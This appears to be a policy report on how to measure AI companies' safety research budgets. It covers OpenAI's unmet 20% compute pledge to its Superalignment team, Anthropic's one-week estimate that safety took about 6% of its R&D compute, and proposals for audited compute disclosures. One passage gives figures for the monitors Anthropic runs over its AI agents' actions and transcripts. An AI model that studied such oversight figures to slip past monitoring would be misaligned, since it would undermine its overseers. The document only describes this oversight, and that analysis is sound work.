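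Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final training runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test. Safety research consists largely of experiments, so its share of compute spending will often be higher than its share of operations performed. For example, if safety jobs ran at 10% utilisation and capabilities jobs at 30%, a company that spent a third of its compute budget on safety would devote only a seventh of its operations to it.

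The price of compute also depends on the contract. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year deals, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company that buys comparable compute at two prices has to decide which price to charge each team.

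Suppose a developer buys 80 units of compute at $1 each under a long contract and 20 units at $2 each at short notice, for a total of $120. Its safety team uses 10 units. Safety accounts for 8% of the bill at the long-contract price, 10% at the average price and 17% at the short-notice price. The finance department could defend any of these figures. For instance, it could justify 17% by arguing that the company had to buy the expensive units because safety needed some of the cheap ones.

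Over longer periods, the price of computation has fallen. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. At that rate, a safety compute budget held at $100 million would buy 2.7 times as much computation after three years, although the accounts would show no growth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that unit costs are falling across the industry while total spending rises, because usage is growing even faster. Falling prices don't change safety's share of the compute bill if they affect every team equally, but they make dollar amounts from different years hard to compare.

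Signed contracts are a worse basis for comparison than annual spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure over many years. Dividing one year's safety spending by that total would give a tiny and meaningless percentage.

### Stock, credits and shared costs

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and accountants record the value of those shares as an expense even though no cash leaves the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges. On revenue of $17 billion, the adjusted and unadjusted results differ by about $3.1 billion. A programme that matches employees' donations accounts for $2 billion of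 this, so stock-based pay was probably around $1.1 billion for the quarter.

Leaving stock out of a safety budget would understate what researchers cost, but including it makes the budget depend on the company's share price. If the price doubled and the company kept granting each new researcher the same number of shares, the recorded cost of new grants would double without any extra research.

Counting stock has less effect on safety's share of the budget. A company might spend 74% of its R&D budget on compute and 26% on pay, with about a third of the pay in stock. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the pay, its share of the budget is 9.6% if stock is counted and 8.6% if it isn't.

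The donation programme could also lead to double counting. If employees gave some of the matched money to safety charities, Anthropic might reasonably want to count its contribution, but the charities would count the same money when they spent it. Recording the contribution under the OECD's separate heading for payments to outsiders would avoid this.

Cloud credits, which let a customer use a provider's chips free or at a discount, can make reported compute spending too low or too high. If a cloud company gives a university group credits with a list price of $1 million, for chips that cost the provider $400,000 to run, the group could record no compute spending while the provider announces a $1 million gift to safety research. The most informative figure is probably what an ordinary customer would have paid for the same chips, which is often below the list price in a market with large discounts.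 Counting chip-hours instead avoids the valuation problem.

Shared costs are harder to assign, because several teams use the same buildings, security staff and data systems. Suppose a company has $500 million of shared R&D costs, and safety has 10% of the research staff and 6% of the R&D compute. Assigning the costs by share of staff adds $50 million to the safety budget, while assigning them by share of compute adds $30 million. Using one method consistently matters more than which method is used, because a company could otherwise switch whenever the other gave a better result.

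When an AI laboratory is part of a conglomerate, even its total budget may be unclear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products. Anyone calculating DeepMind's R&D budget would face the same uncertainty, and would also have to guess what Google charges the laboratory for chips.

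### What money captures and staff counts miss

Money is most useful as a measure when a few people use a great deal of compute. Suppose three researchers spend four weeks testing a new model for dangerous capabilities, with 500 chips running day and night. They use 336,000 chip-hours, which cost about $500,000 to $1 million at Denain and Wu's prices. If each researcher costs the company $500,000 a year, their combined pay for the four weeks is about $115,000.

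A staff count would record three people, or about 0.23 full-time equivalents for the year. It would give the same result for three policy researchers who spent those weeks on laptops writing a report. Spending on the two projects would differ by a factor of five to ten, which reflects the resources involved much better.

Tests for dangerous capabilities could become a larger part of safety budgets. Bengio and colleagues describe current tests as spot-checks, which can sometimes reveal a capability but can't reliably rule one out. Trying more tasks, settings and ways of drawing out a model's abilities would require many more runs, but not necessarily a larger team. Spending would also include the cost of AI agents that do part of the researchers' work.

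The recorded cost of a test depends on who runs it. A developer uses its own chips at cost, while an outside evaluator might pay the normal customer price for access to the model, or might get access free. The evaluator could therefore report a much higher cost than the developer for the same test, or no cost at all.

Counting money also biases the measure toward people with high salaries. A doctoral student may cost a tenth as much as a researcher at an AI company and still make an important discovery. Universities and charities will therefore nearly always look less important in dollars than in McAleese's staff count.

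### Philanthropic and government budgets

Foundations commonly publish their grants, and governments publish budgets for their research programmes and AI safety institutes. These figures are easier to check than those in a developer's accounts, because an outsider can often see who received the money, how much they got and what they promised to do with it.

Published grants and public budgets cover only part of the field, however. They leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which employed about 14% of technical safety staff in McAleese's count but probably account for a much larger share of the money, because they pay higher salaries and use far more compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. If 1% of that went to safety, it would come to $500 million, not counting researchers' salaries.

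Grants and spending also overlap. A foundation might give a non-profit $2 million, of which the non-profit passes $500,000 to a university. Adding up what all three report as grants or income could count $2 million of research as $4.5 million. Under the OECD's rule, each organisation counts only the research it does itself, so the non-profit reports $1.5 million and the university $500,000. Timing can still distort the figures, because a foundation may announce a three-year grant as a single sum while the recipient spends it gradually.

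Public funders may provide help that never appears in a safety budget, such as free time on a national supercomputer. Their safety budgets can also include work that isn't R&D. A government safety institute, for example, might pay for research, advice to ministers and international meetings from a single budget. Bengio and colleagues ask public funders to meet the same one-third target as companies, so a government would have to separate these activities before anyone could tell whether it had met the target.

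## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

Three months before Bengio and colleagues asked companies for a third of their R&D budgets, OpenAI pledged a share of its compute. It announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in the post *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

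Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, and people who knew its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20%. That summer, OpenAI told US senators that it was still keeping the promise. The pledge was worded loosely enough that both accounts could be accurate.

### What OpenAI promised

The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. This would take many chips but few people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in July 2023 that the team had about 20 members and was unlikely to exceed 100 within the four years.

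In *24*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Filan (2023) asked Leike why OpenAI had pledged 20% of its compute rather than 5% or 80%. Leike replied that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that a much larger one would have made people doubt that OpenAI could still train frontier models. He thought the pledge might exceed all other investments in alignment combined. He said that nobody really knew how much compute the work would need, so the 20% was more a signal of commitment than an estimate.

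Leike defined "secured to date" as all the compute OpenAI could already use plus all it had ordered. When Filan asked whether the company would keep the same proportion as it acquired more compute, Leike said it depended on how things went. He said the team might need much less, or might need more and have to ask for it.

Wiblin, who interviewed Leike that summer for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, passed on a sceptical listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster. He added that 20% of the compute secured so far might end up small relative to later totals. Leike answered that people should compare the pledge with earlier investment in alignment, which it would increase by much more than a factor of three. He was "pretty confident" that more compute would be available if there was a good plan for using it.

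### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI's researchers get compute from a budget that the company reassesses every quarter, and they can request extra "flex" capacity in between. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team said that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The team got far less through the ordinary budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

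The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the boardroom dispute can't be the whole explanation.

The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

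When Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote in posts quoted by CNN (2024) that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. It said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). That September, William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

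All six of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike and Saunders spoke under their own names and also described a shortage, but neither gave a percentage. There is therefore strong evidence that the team lacked compute, but weaker evidence of how much.

An April 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary.

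### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's posts by thanking him and saying that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about the 20%.

In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV (2024) reported. That answer meant OpenAI could skip the only question that asked for a percentage.

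By then there were several versions of the promise.

| Statement | 20% of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | compute secured to date | four years | superintelligence alignment |
| Letter from members of the US Senate, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | none given | research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | computing resources OpenAI had secured | several years | safety work across the company |
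| Altman's post on X, August 2024, quoted by NDTV | "the computing resources" | none given | safety work across the company |

Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company. He was right that the compute was not only for the Superalignment team. Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that it was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might use a lot of it to scale up a method. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute.

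Counting all safety work toward the pledge, not just superintelligence alignment, is harder to defend. In the announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work would add to its existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and other risks. Leike told Filan that aligning the company's current models already involved probably more than a hundred people, or even hundreds. Much of this was mixed-purpose work. If it all counts, OpenAI might have met a good part of the pledge the day OpenAI announced it, without reallocating any compute.

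The distinction also limits what Kahn's sources can prove. They knew what one team received, and other teams could have been using compute for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI could have answered the report by publishing how much those teams used, but Kwon's letter didn't include that figure.

Altman gave an even broader description in 2026, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reports. An OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

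### How much compute the pledge could mean

The team didn't know how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The difference is very large when a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI used one unit of compute in the first year of the pledge and three times as much in each following year. It would use 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, or 40 in total. If the pledge meant 20% of the first year's compute, spread over four years, safety's share would be:

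0.2 ÷ (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 0.2 ÷ 40 = 0.5%

The tripling is an assumption based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. OpenAI's own figures show a similar growth rate. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives the company's computing capacity, measured by electrical power, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

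| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of four-year total | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's compute, spread evenly | 0.2 units | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% of the first year's chips, set aside for all four years | 0.8 units | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of each year's compute | 2 units | 5% | 5% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 8 units | 20% | 20% |

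Safety gets 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Even "5% a year" could mean either 5% of the first year's total each year, which amounts to 0.2 units over the four years (the top row), or 5% of whatever OpenAI has each year, which amounts to ten times as much.

The pledge can't mean 20% of each year's compute, because the words "secured to date" fix the total in July 2023. The most natural reading is probably that OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its chips for four years, since a company secures chips or access to them, not a single year's worth of computation. But many people understood the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Wiblin introduced Leike's interview by saying that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to the project. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has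 secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy.

Counting purchase orders makes the base larger, by an amount only OpenAI knew. If the orders in July 2023 covered all of the second year's compute, the base would be three units instead of one. A fifth of that base, used once, would be 0.6 units, or 1.5% of the four-year total. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of the same chips as they arrived and kept them for safety until the end of the fourth year, the share would be 5%.

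#### Late delivery

The announcement gave a four-year period but no schedule, so OpenAI could provide 1% of the original total in each of the first three years and the remaining 17% in the fourth. That 17% would be about 0.6% of OpenAI's compute that year.

The case for starting slowly was reasonable. Leike told Filan that the team still had to work out how to use the compute wisely, and an automated researcher would need most of it once built. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI turned down requests from a team that had used so little.

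Because the pledge has no schedule, outsiders can't show that OpenAI has broken its literal terms until July 2027. Going by Friar's figures and ignoring chips on order, 20% of a year's computing at 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatt-years, which OpenAI's whole 2025 fleet could supply in about eight days. The company could therefore neglect the pledge for most of the four years and still technically meet the least generous reading of it near the end.

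#### What the reported 1–2% would mean

The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% also depends on which year's total it refers to. OpenAI had about three times as much capacity in 2024 as in 2023, so 1–2% of its 2024 compute would be 3–6% of its 2023 compute. That is roughly on schedule for a promise of 5% of the 2023 total each year. If the figure refers to the 2023 total, the team received between a fifth and two fifths of the promised 5%.

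Under either calculation, the team's share of compute was far below 20%. It was also well short of what Leike seems to have expected when he said that a good plan would get more compute than OpenAI had promised.

### Which chips count

A company can keep a promise to give safety researchers a share of its chips and still give them the slowest ones. Suppose it has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each old chip does a third as much work per hour as a new one. Together, the chips do as much work as about 67 new ones. If the safety team gets 20 old chips, it has 20% of the chips but 10% of the computing power.

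Counting in H100-equivalents would correct for the difference in speed between old and new chips, but not fully for the difference in which models they can run. The newest models may be difficult or slow to run on old hardware with less memory. A safety team that wants to study the company's latest model needs some of the same equipment as the people building it.

A company can have ordinary reasons to give different teams different chips. OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and uses cheaper infrastructure for high-volume work, according to Friar. Small safety experiments may also run well on old chips. But Leike's strategy was to find methods that improve as researchers add compute, and OpenAI could hardly have tested it at scale with only old chips that made up 1–2% of its compute.

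### What a checkable compute pledge has to specify

OpenAI could have prevented most of these disputes with a few more sentences. A pledge like this needs to state:

- **The total.** It should say whether the total includes chips on order and the compute used to serve customers, and whether it stays fixed or grows with the company.
- **The schedule.** A minimum for each quarter would let people notice a shortfall early.
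- **The work that counts.** The pledge should also say how much compute that work already receives, so that nobody can mistake existing work for new effort.
- **The unit.** H100-equivalent hours are better than a count of chips.
- **What the company has to do.** It could promise that safety researchers will use the compute, or only that they can have it if they ask.

For example, OpenAI might have promised that research on aligning superintelligence would receive at least 20% of the H100-equivalent hours it used for R&D in every quarter until June 2027. An auditor with access to the company's records could have checked that. This promise would also have cost far more than the actual pledge, because the amount of compute promised would have grown with the company.

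A pledge of a fixed amount would be simpler because it wouldn't depend on any total. For example, a company could promise 10 million H100-equivalent hours a year, or about 1,140 H100s running constantly. This would reveal something about the size of the company's fleet if readers knew what percentage it represented. The pledge would also matter less as the company grew, although everyone could see that from the start.

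It is harder to choose between promising use and promising access. A target for use carries the same risk of waste as the one-third budget target, and Leike said that the team might need much less than 20%. A promise of access avoids that waste, but the company can then say that low use reflects low demand. One solution is to forbid managers to refuse a safety team's request while the team is below its share, and to require the company to record every request and refusal. Under that rule, the refusals described by Kahn's sources would have been clear breaches, and the team would have known about them within the first few months.

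### Whether staff or money would have worked better

If OpenAI had pledged 20% of its staff instead, it would still have needed to define the total, its date and the work that counted. Growth would have reduced the pledged share less, though, because companies add people more slowly than chips. If staff doubled each year, a safety team fixed at 20% of the first year's workforce would supply 0.8 ÷ (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), or about 5%, of the four-year total of staff time. For chips that triple each year, the equivalent figure is 2%.

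Outsiders could also have checked a staff pledge more easily, but headcount wouldn't have shown that the Superalignment team's researchers couldn't get the chips they asked for. The team still grew slightly, from about 20 members when OpenAI announced it to about 25 when OpenAI disbanded it.

A pledge in dollars would have been closer to the compute pledge, sharing some of its strengths and faults. A fifth of the 2023 compute budget, spread over four years, would also amount to only 0.5% of total compute spending in that period if spending tripled annually. But company accounts cover fixed periods, so people would have expected a figure for each year. A dollar figure could also have shown whether the safety team was using old hardware, because old chips cost less to rent, but only if OpenAI charged each team for the specific chips it used. If it charged every team the same average price per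 chip-hour, the safety team's spending would look the same on the oldest chips as on the newest.

OpenAI would have had to state in the pledge whether making ChatGPT safer counted towards a promise about superintelligence, even if it had chosen staff, money or another unit instead of compute.

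## Anthropic's one-week measurement of safety compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, estimated that safety work took about 6% of AI R&D compute. The estimate covered 13 to 20 July, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI had not given the senators this kind of percentage.

A few days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic offered three measurements that could help outsiders follow the pace of development: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), and how it divides its compute. Wheatley quotes the company as wanting to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Anthropic also said it would expect the numbers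 to change if developers coordinated a slowdown, and it measured the 6% while it was still competing without one.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic divided its safety compute by its AI R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Including those chips would have lowered the share to perhaps 4%, assuming the split in Larsen and Dean's illustration.

Idle chips affect the safety share less. Larsen and Dean put them in a separate category, 7% of the fleet, which covers spares, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use. Counting them all as R&D would lower the safety share in their illustration from 5.9% to 5.3%. Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 explains how Anthropic classified its idle chips.

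They also don't describe how Anthropic sorted individual computing jobs. Anthropic could have sorted them by the team that ran each job, the researcher's stated purpose, or an inspection of the code. The choice matters because capabilities work uses so much more compute than safety work. If 3% of the compute labelled as capabilities was really for safety, correcting the mistake would raise the safety share from 6% to almost 9%. Correcting a 3% error in the compute labelled as safety would lower the share by only 0.2 percentage points.

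Anthropic counted mixed-purpose work as capabilities work and left out the compute used by safeguard classifiers. Anthropic called its estimate of safety compute conservative for these reasons, according to IT之家.

The rule on mixed-purpose work makes it hard to accuse Anthropic of inflating the number, since a company trying to look good would have counted that work as safety. Larsen and Dean use the same rule. Westover and Sheffield consider a stricter one, which would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work and so reduce Anthropic's safety share to zero. That rule would be simple and hard to evade, but they prefer a narrower definition of capabilities work, partly because a narrower one lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety.

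Anthropic's rule has a drawback, however. Researchers who develop safety methods for real products will often improve those products too, and their compute then counts as capabilities work. A company whose safety researchers studied only problems of no commercial interest would report a higher safety share for the same number of chips.

Anthropic probably left out the classifiers because running them is part of operating a product. By the OECD's definition, screening a customer's messages with a finished classifier isn't R&D, although building a better classifier would be.

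The monitors that Anthropic runs on its own AI agents are harder to classify. One checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, IT之家 reports. A second system reviews finished work, marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. This checking uses compute and is clearly protective, but it is also part of running agents for R&D, so an accountant could reasonably count it as safety work, as a safeguard like the classifiers, or as overhead.

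### How much the rules change the figure

Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of R&D compute that week, including 6 for work that served only safety. The effect of the two rules also depends on the sizes of the categories they exclude, so the table assumes 10 or 20 units for mixed-purpose work and 5.9 units for safeguard classifiers. The classifier figure matches the ratio of classifier compute to R&D compute in Larsen and Dean's illustration.

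The classifiers were outside the original 100 units, so including them increases the total as well as the safety compute:

(6 + 5.9) ÷ (100 + 5.9) = about 11%

| Rule | Safety share with 10 mixed units | Safety share with 20 mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rules | 6% | 6% |
| Half of mixed-purpose work counts as safety | 11% | 16% |
| All mixed-purpose work counts as safety | 16% | 26% |
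| Classifiers count, mixed-purpose work does not | 11% | 11% |
| Both count in full | 21% | 30% |

A rival that used its chips the same way Anthropic did could therefore report a share up to five times as high. The rule on mixed-purpose work has the larger effect unless that category is very small. That rule alone would raise the share to one third if mixed-purpose work made up about 27% of R&D compute.

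Anthropic could remove most of this uncertainty by reporting compute for mixed-purpose work and for classifiers separately. Readers could then apply their own counting rules, and Anthropic would not have to defend its choice.

### The disputed 12% figure

Anthropic published a second percentage for the same week, about 12%, and news reports disagree about what it measures.

According to EconoTimes, AI-driven R&D made up about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, so the figure would measure automation rather than safety. IT之家 instead reports that safety research took about 12% of the compute within AI-driven R&D. If so, safety's share of compute was twice as high in AI-driven R&D as in Anthropic's R&D overall.

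If EconoTimes's reading is right, AI-driven R&D used 12% of R&D compute and safety used 6%. All, some or none of the safety compute could have been AI-driven, so anywhere from none to half of the AI-driven compute could have gone to safety.

If IT之家 is right, AI-driven R&D can't have used more than half of all R&D compute. Safety received 6 of every 100 units in total, and 12% of anything over 50 units is more than 6. Suppose AI-driven R&D used 25 units. Safety would then have received 3 of those 25, or 12%, and 3 of the other 75, or 4%. Anthropic's AI-driven research would have given safety three times the share that its other research did, which would be remarkable.

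EconoTimes's reading seems more likely. It reports that Anthropic discussed using compute figures to control the pace of development in two ways, by reserving compute for safety and by limiting the share available to AI research agents. A company would need the 6% figure for the first and the share of R&D compute that is AI-driven for the second. IT之家 may also have mistranslated its English original. But it published within a day and gave far more detail than EconoTimes, whose short article appeared five weeks later.

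Both outlets report 6% for safety, so that is the figure to quote. On either outlet's reading, 12% is not Anthropic's safety share.

### Why a small share can hide a lot of work

Anthropic cautions that safety research needs less compute than frontier training, but this difference may explain less than it seems to about why the safety share was only 6%. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute at Anthropic as at the three developers Denain and Wu studied, excluding those runs from the total would raise the safety share only to 7% or 8%.

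Safety experiments may also need fewer chips than capabilities experiments. But the 6% share could equally mean that safety researchers asked for more compute and didn't get it, as people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said happened there. Anthropic would have to publish how much compute its safety researchers requested and how much they received for readers to tell these explanations apart.

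#### Efficiency

A compute share also makes efficiency gains in safety research look like reduced effort. If Anthropic's safety researchers learned to run the same tests with half as much compute, and capabilities teams used the freed chips, the safety share would drop from 6% to 3% with no loss of safety work.

Counting safeguard classifiers would make this problem worse, because developers have a strong commercial reason to make them cheaper. Under the rule that includes them, halving their compute would reduce the share in the example above from 11% to about 9%, even if they screened as many messages as before. This is a good reason to keep them out of the main figure.

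Efficiency gains in capabilities work cause the opposite error. If capabilities researchers got twice as much from every chip and kept using the same number of chips, the safety share would stay at 6% while capabilities advanced faster.

The problem gets worse if a government or a voluntary agreement sets a minimum share. A company close to the minimum would have a reason to keep its safety experiments wasteful. Reporting the number of completed tests or studies as well as the compute would help, although that number is easy to inflate too.

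#### Shares and amounts

Six per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute is still a large amount. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that was for R&D, 6% would be roughly $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. That is nearly three times what Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023.

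Growth at this speed makes the share hard to maintain. If safety spending doubled in a year while all other R&D compute spending kept pace with the company's fourfold growth, the share would fall by roughly half, to about 3%. A critic could accurately cite that drop even though Anthropic had doubled its safety spending.

#### A single week

Anthropic describes its figures as a snapshot, and one week of data can't show a trend. That week may not even be typical of its quarter, because safety testing tends to increase before a company releases a model, and a large training run can occupy much of the company's computing capacity for weeks.

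If safety took 12% of R&D compute in the two weeks before a release and 6% in the other eleven weeks of the quarter, the average would be 6.9%, but a one-week measurement could give either 6% or 12%. Anthropic published two months after the week it measured, which gave it time to compare several weeks and pick a flattering one. Nothing suggests that it did, and a company trying to look good might have chosen a week with a figure higher than 6%. Announcing the week in advance, or publishing every week, would prevent a company from choosing a week after seeing the results.

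### Whether outsiders could check it

Anthropic argues for measuring compute because it is the main resource AI development runs on, so its allocation shows where a developer is concentrating its efforts and how this changes over time. Anthropic also considers compute easier to verify than most other inputs, and therefore thinks it could become "a critical lever in a future pacing effort" (quoted in Wheatley).

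The second argument is strongest for the total. Chips are expensive and draw a lot of power, and a company has purchase contracts, electricity bills and job logs for them. It would be hard to invent a million chip-hours that don't appear in any of these records.

The argument is weaker for the split between safety and capabilities. An auditor might confirm that a job ran for 10,000 chip-hours and still disagree with the company about whether it was safety work.

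David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, writes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. David claims no expertise, and the post concerns an international treaty, where each side would have a reason to cheat. Anthropic's figure should be easier to check than compliance with a treaty, because an auditor invited by a company could read its logs.

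Even then, a small share is hard to verify precisely. Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could limit the error in compute reports to about 6% when companies have much to gain by cheating. If they mean 6% of all compute, that may be accurate enough to check a cap on capabilities research, which takes most of the compute in their example. But an error that size would exceed the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

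Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measurements like this one, verify safety practices and report incidents. The company calls the current measures prototypes and accepts that comparisons between developers would need common methods and independent verification, according to IT之家.

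### Press coverage and figures from other companies

The safety share attracted little attention at first. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) and *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, from the local news site KSL, both led with a figure from the company's new index of research automation. EconoTimes put the 6% in a headline, but only in late October. In November, Lifland and then Larsen and Dean called for companies to publish this kind of breakdown regularly and have outsiders audit it.

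Larsen and Dean's example gives almost the same safety share of R&D compute as Anthropic's 6% estimate, but their numbers are illustrative, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable figure by early December 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did publish the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to be a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026) responded by releasing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that developers rarely share such data. The loss curves help outsiders see how fast models are improving, but they don't show how much work goes into making the models safe.

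Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure within about a month, but eleven weeks after Anthropic published its safety share, OpenAI had not published an equivalent. Incentives may partly explain the difference. A company can use a falling loss curve to advertise its progress, but critics can easily quote a safety share of 6% against it, and a rival with a lower share would look even worse.

The closest figure for OpenAI is the New Yorker's report that the Superalignment team received 1–2% of the company's compute. That figure covers one team before its closure in 2024 and appears to be a share of all compute, while Anthropic's covers safety work across the company in 2026 and is a share of R&D compute only. Because of these differences, the figures don't show that Anthropic does three to six times as much.

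## The proposal for audited compute disclosures

Outsiders could compare figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers if every company used the same categories and let an auditor check the result. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed such a system for compute. Lifland argued for it on 10 November, and Larsen and Dean published a detailed method a week later. They call these regular, audited reports verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD).

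The group wants to slow AI development, and a measure of safety effort would be a by-product. Lifland calls the goal "pacing", which means delaying when companies develop AI systems of a given capability. The restriction he most favours is a cap on the compute a company may use for AI R&D, which nobody can enforce without knowing where the compute goes. The same records would help enforce other rules. For example, if a company agreed to wait some months before using each new model in its own research, an auditor would have to confirm that none of its chips were running the model early.

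Auditing matters more than publication for enforcing a cap, and Lifland treats public figures as desirable but less necessary. People who want to compare companies' safety effort need the public figures, because a confidential version of the scheme could enforce a cap without giving them any data.

### From computing job to published percentage

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including the job's chip-hours, chip type and time. For an R&D job, Larsen and Dean also want the log to show who owns it, which code and datasets it uses, and which AI agent, if any, started it. For customer use, the company records the model, the amount of text and whether it will later train on the exchange. It also keeps a transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain that customer's data. The links between jobs should let an auditor trace an experiment back through a chain of AI agents.

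Anthropic doesn't appear to keep accounts like this yet. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". According to Gan, Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for its one-week estimate of safety's share.

Next, the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours. It then sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, using AI models for some of the sorting and people for the rest. It also estimates idle compute.

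Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, give the chip-conversion ratios, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the compute they used.

This sample would detect large-scale mislabelling more reliably than small-scale mislabelling. Suppose a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities work, and a reader could recognise such work from its description. With 30 independent draws, the chance that none would be capabilities work is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth of the compute were mislabelled, the chance would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

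Larsen and Dean also want penalties for false reports. A company could begin by including the figures in the safety framework required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later, it could put them in its financial disclosures, where misreporting carries more liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully before signing them.

### The illustrative disclosure

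Larsen and Dean give a full breakdown for their made-up company, before and after it slows down.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The "before" column adds up to 98%. The other 2% seems to be customer use, such as chats, that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count this as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities total to 66%.

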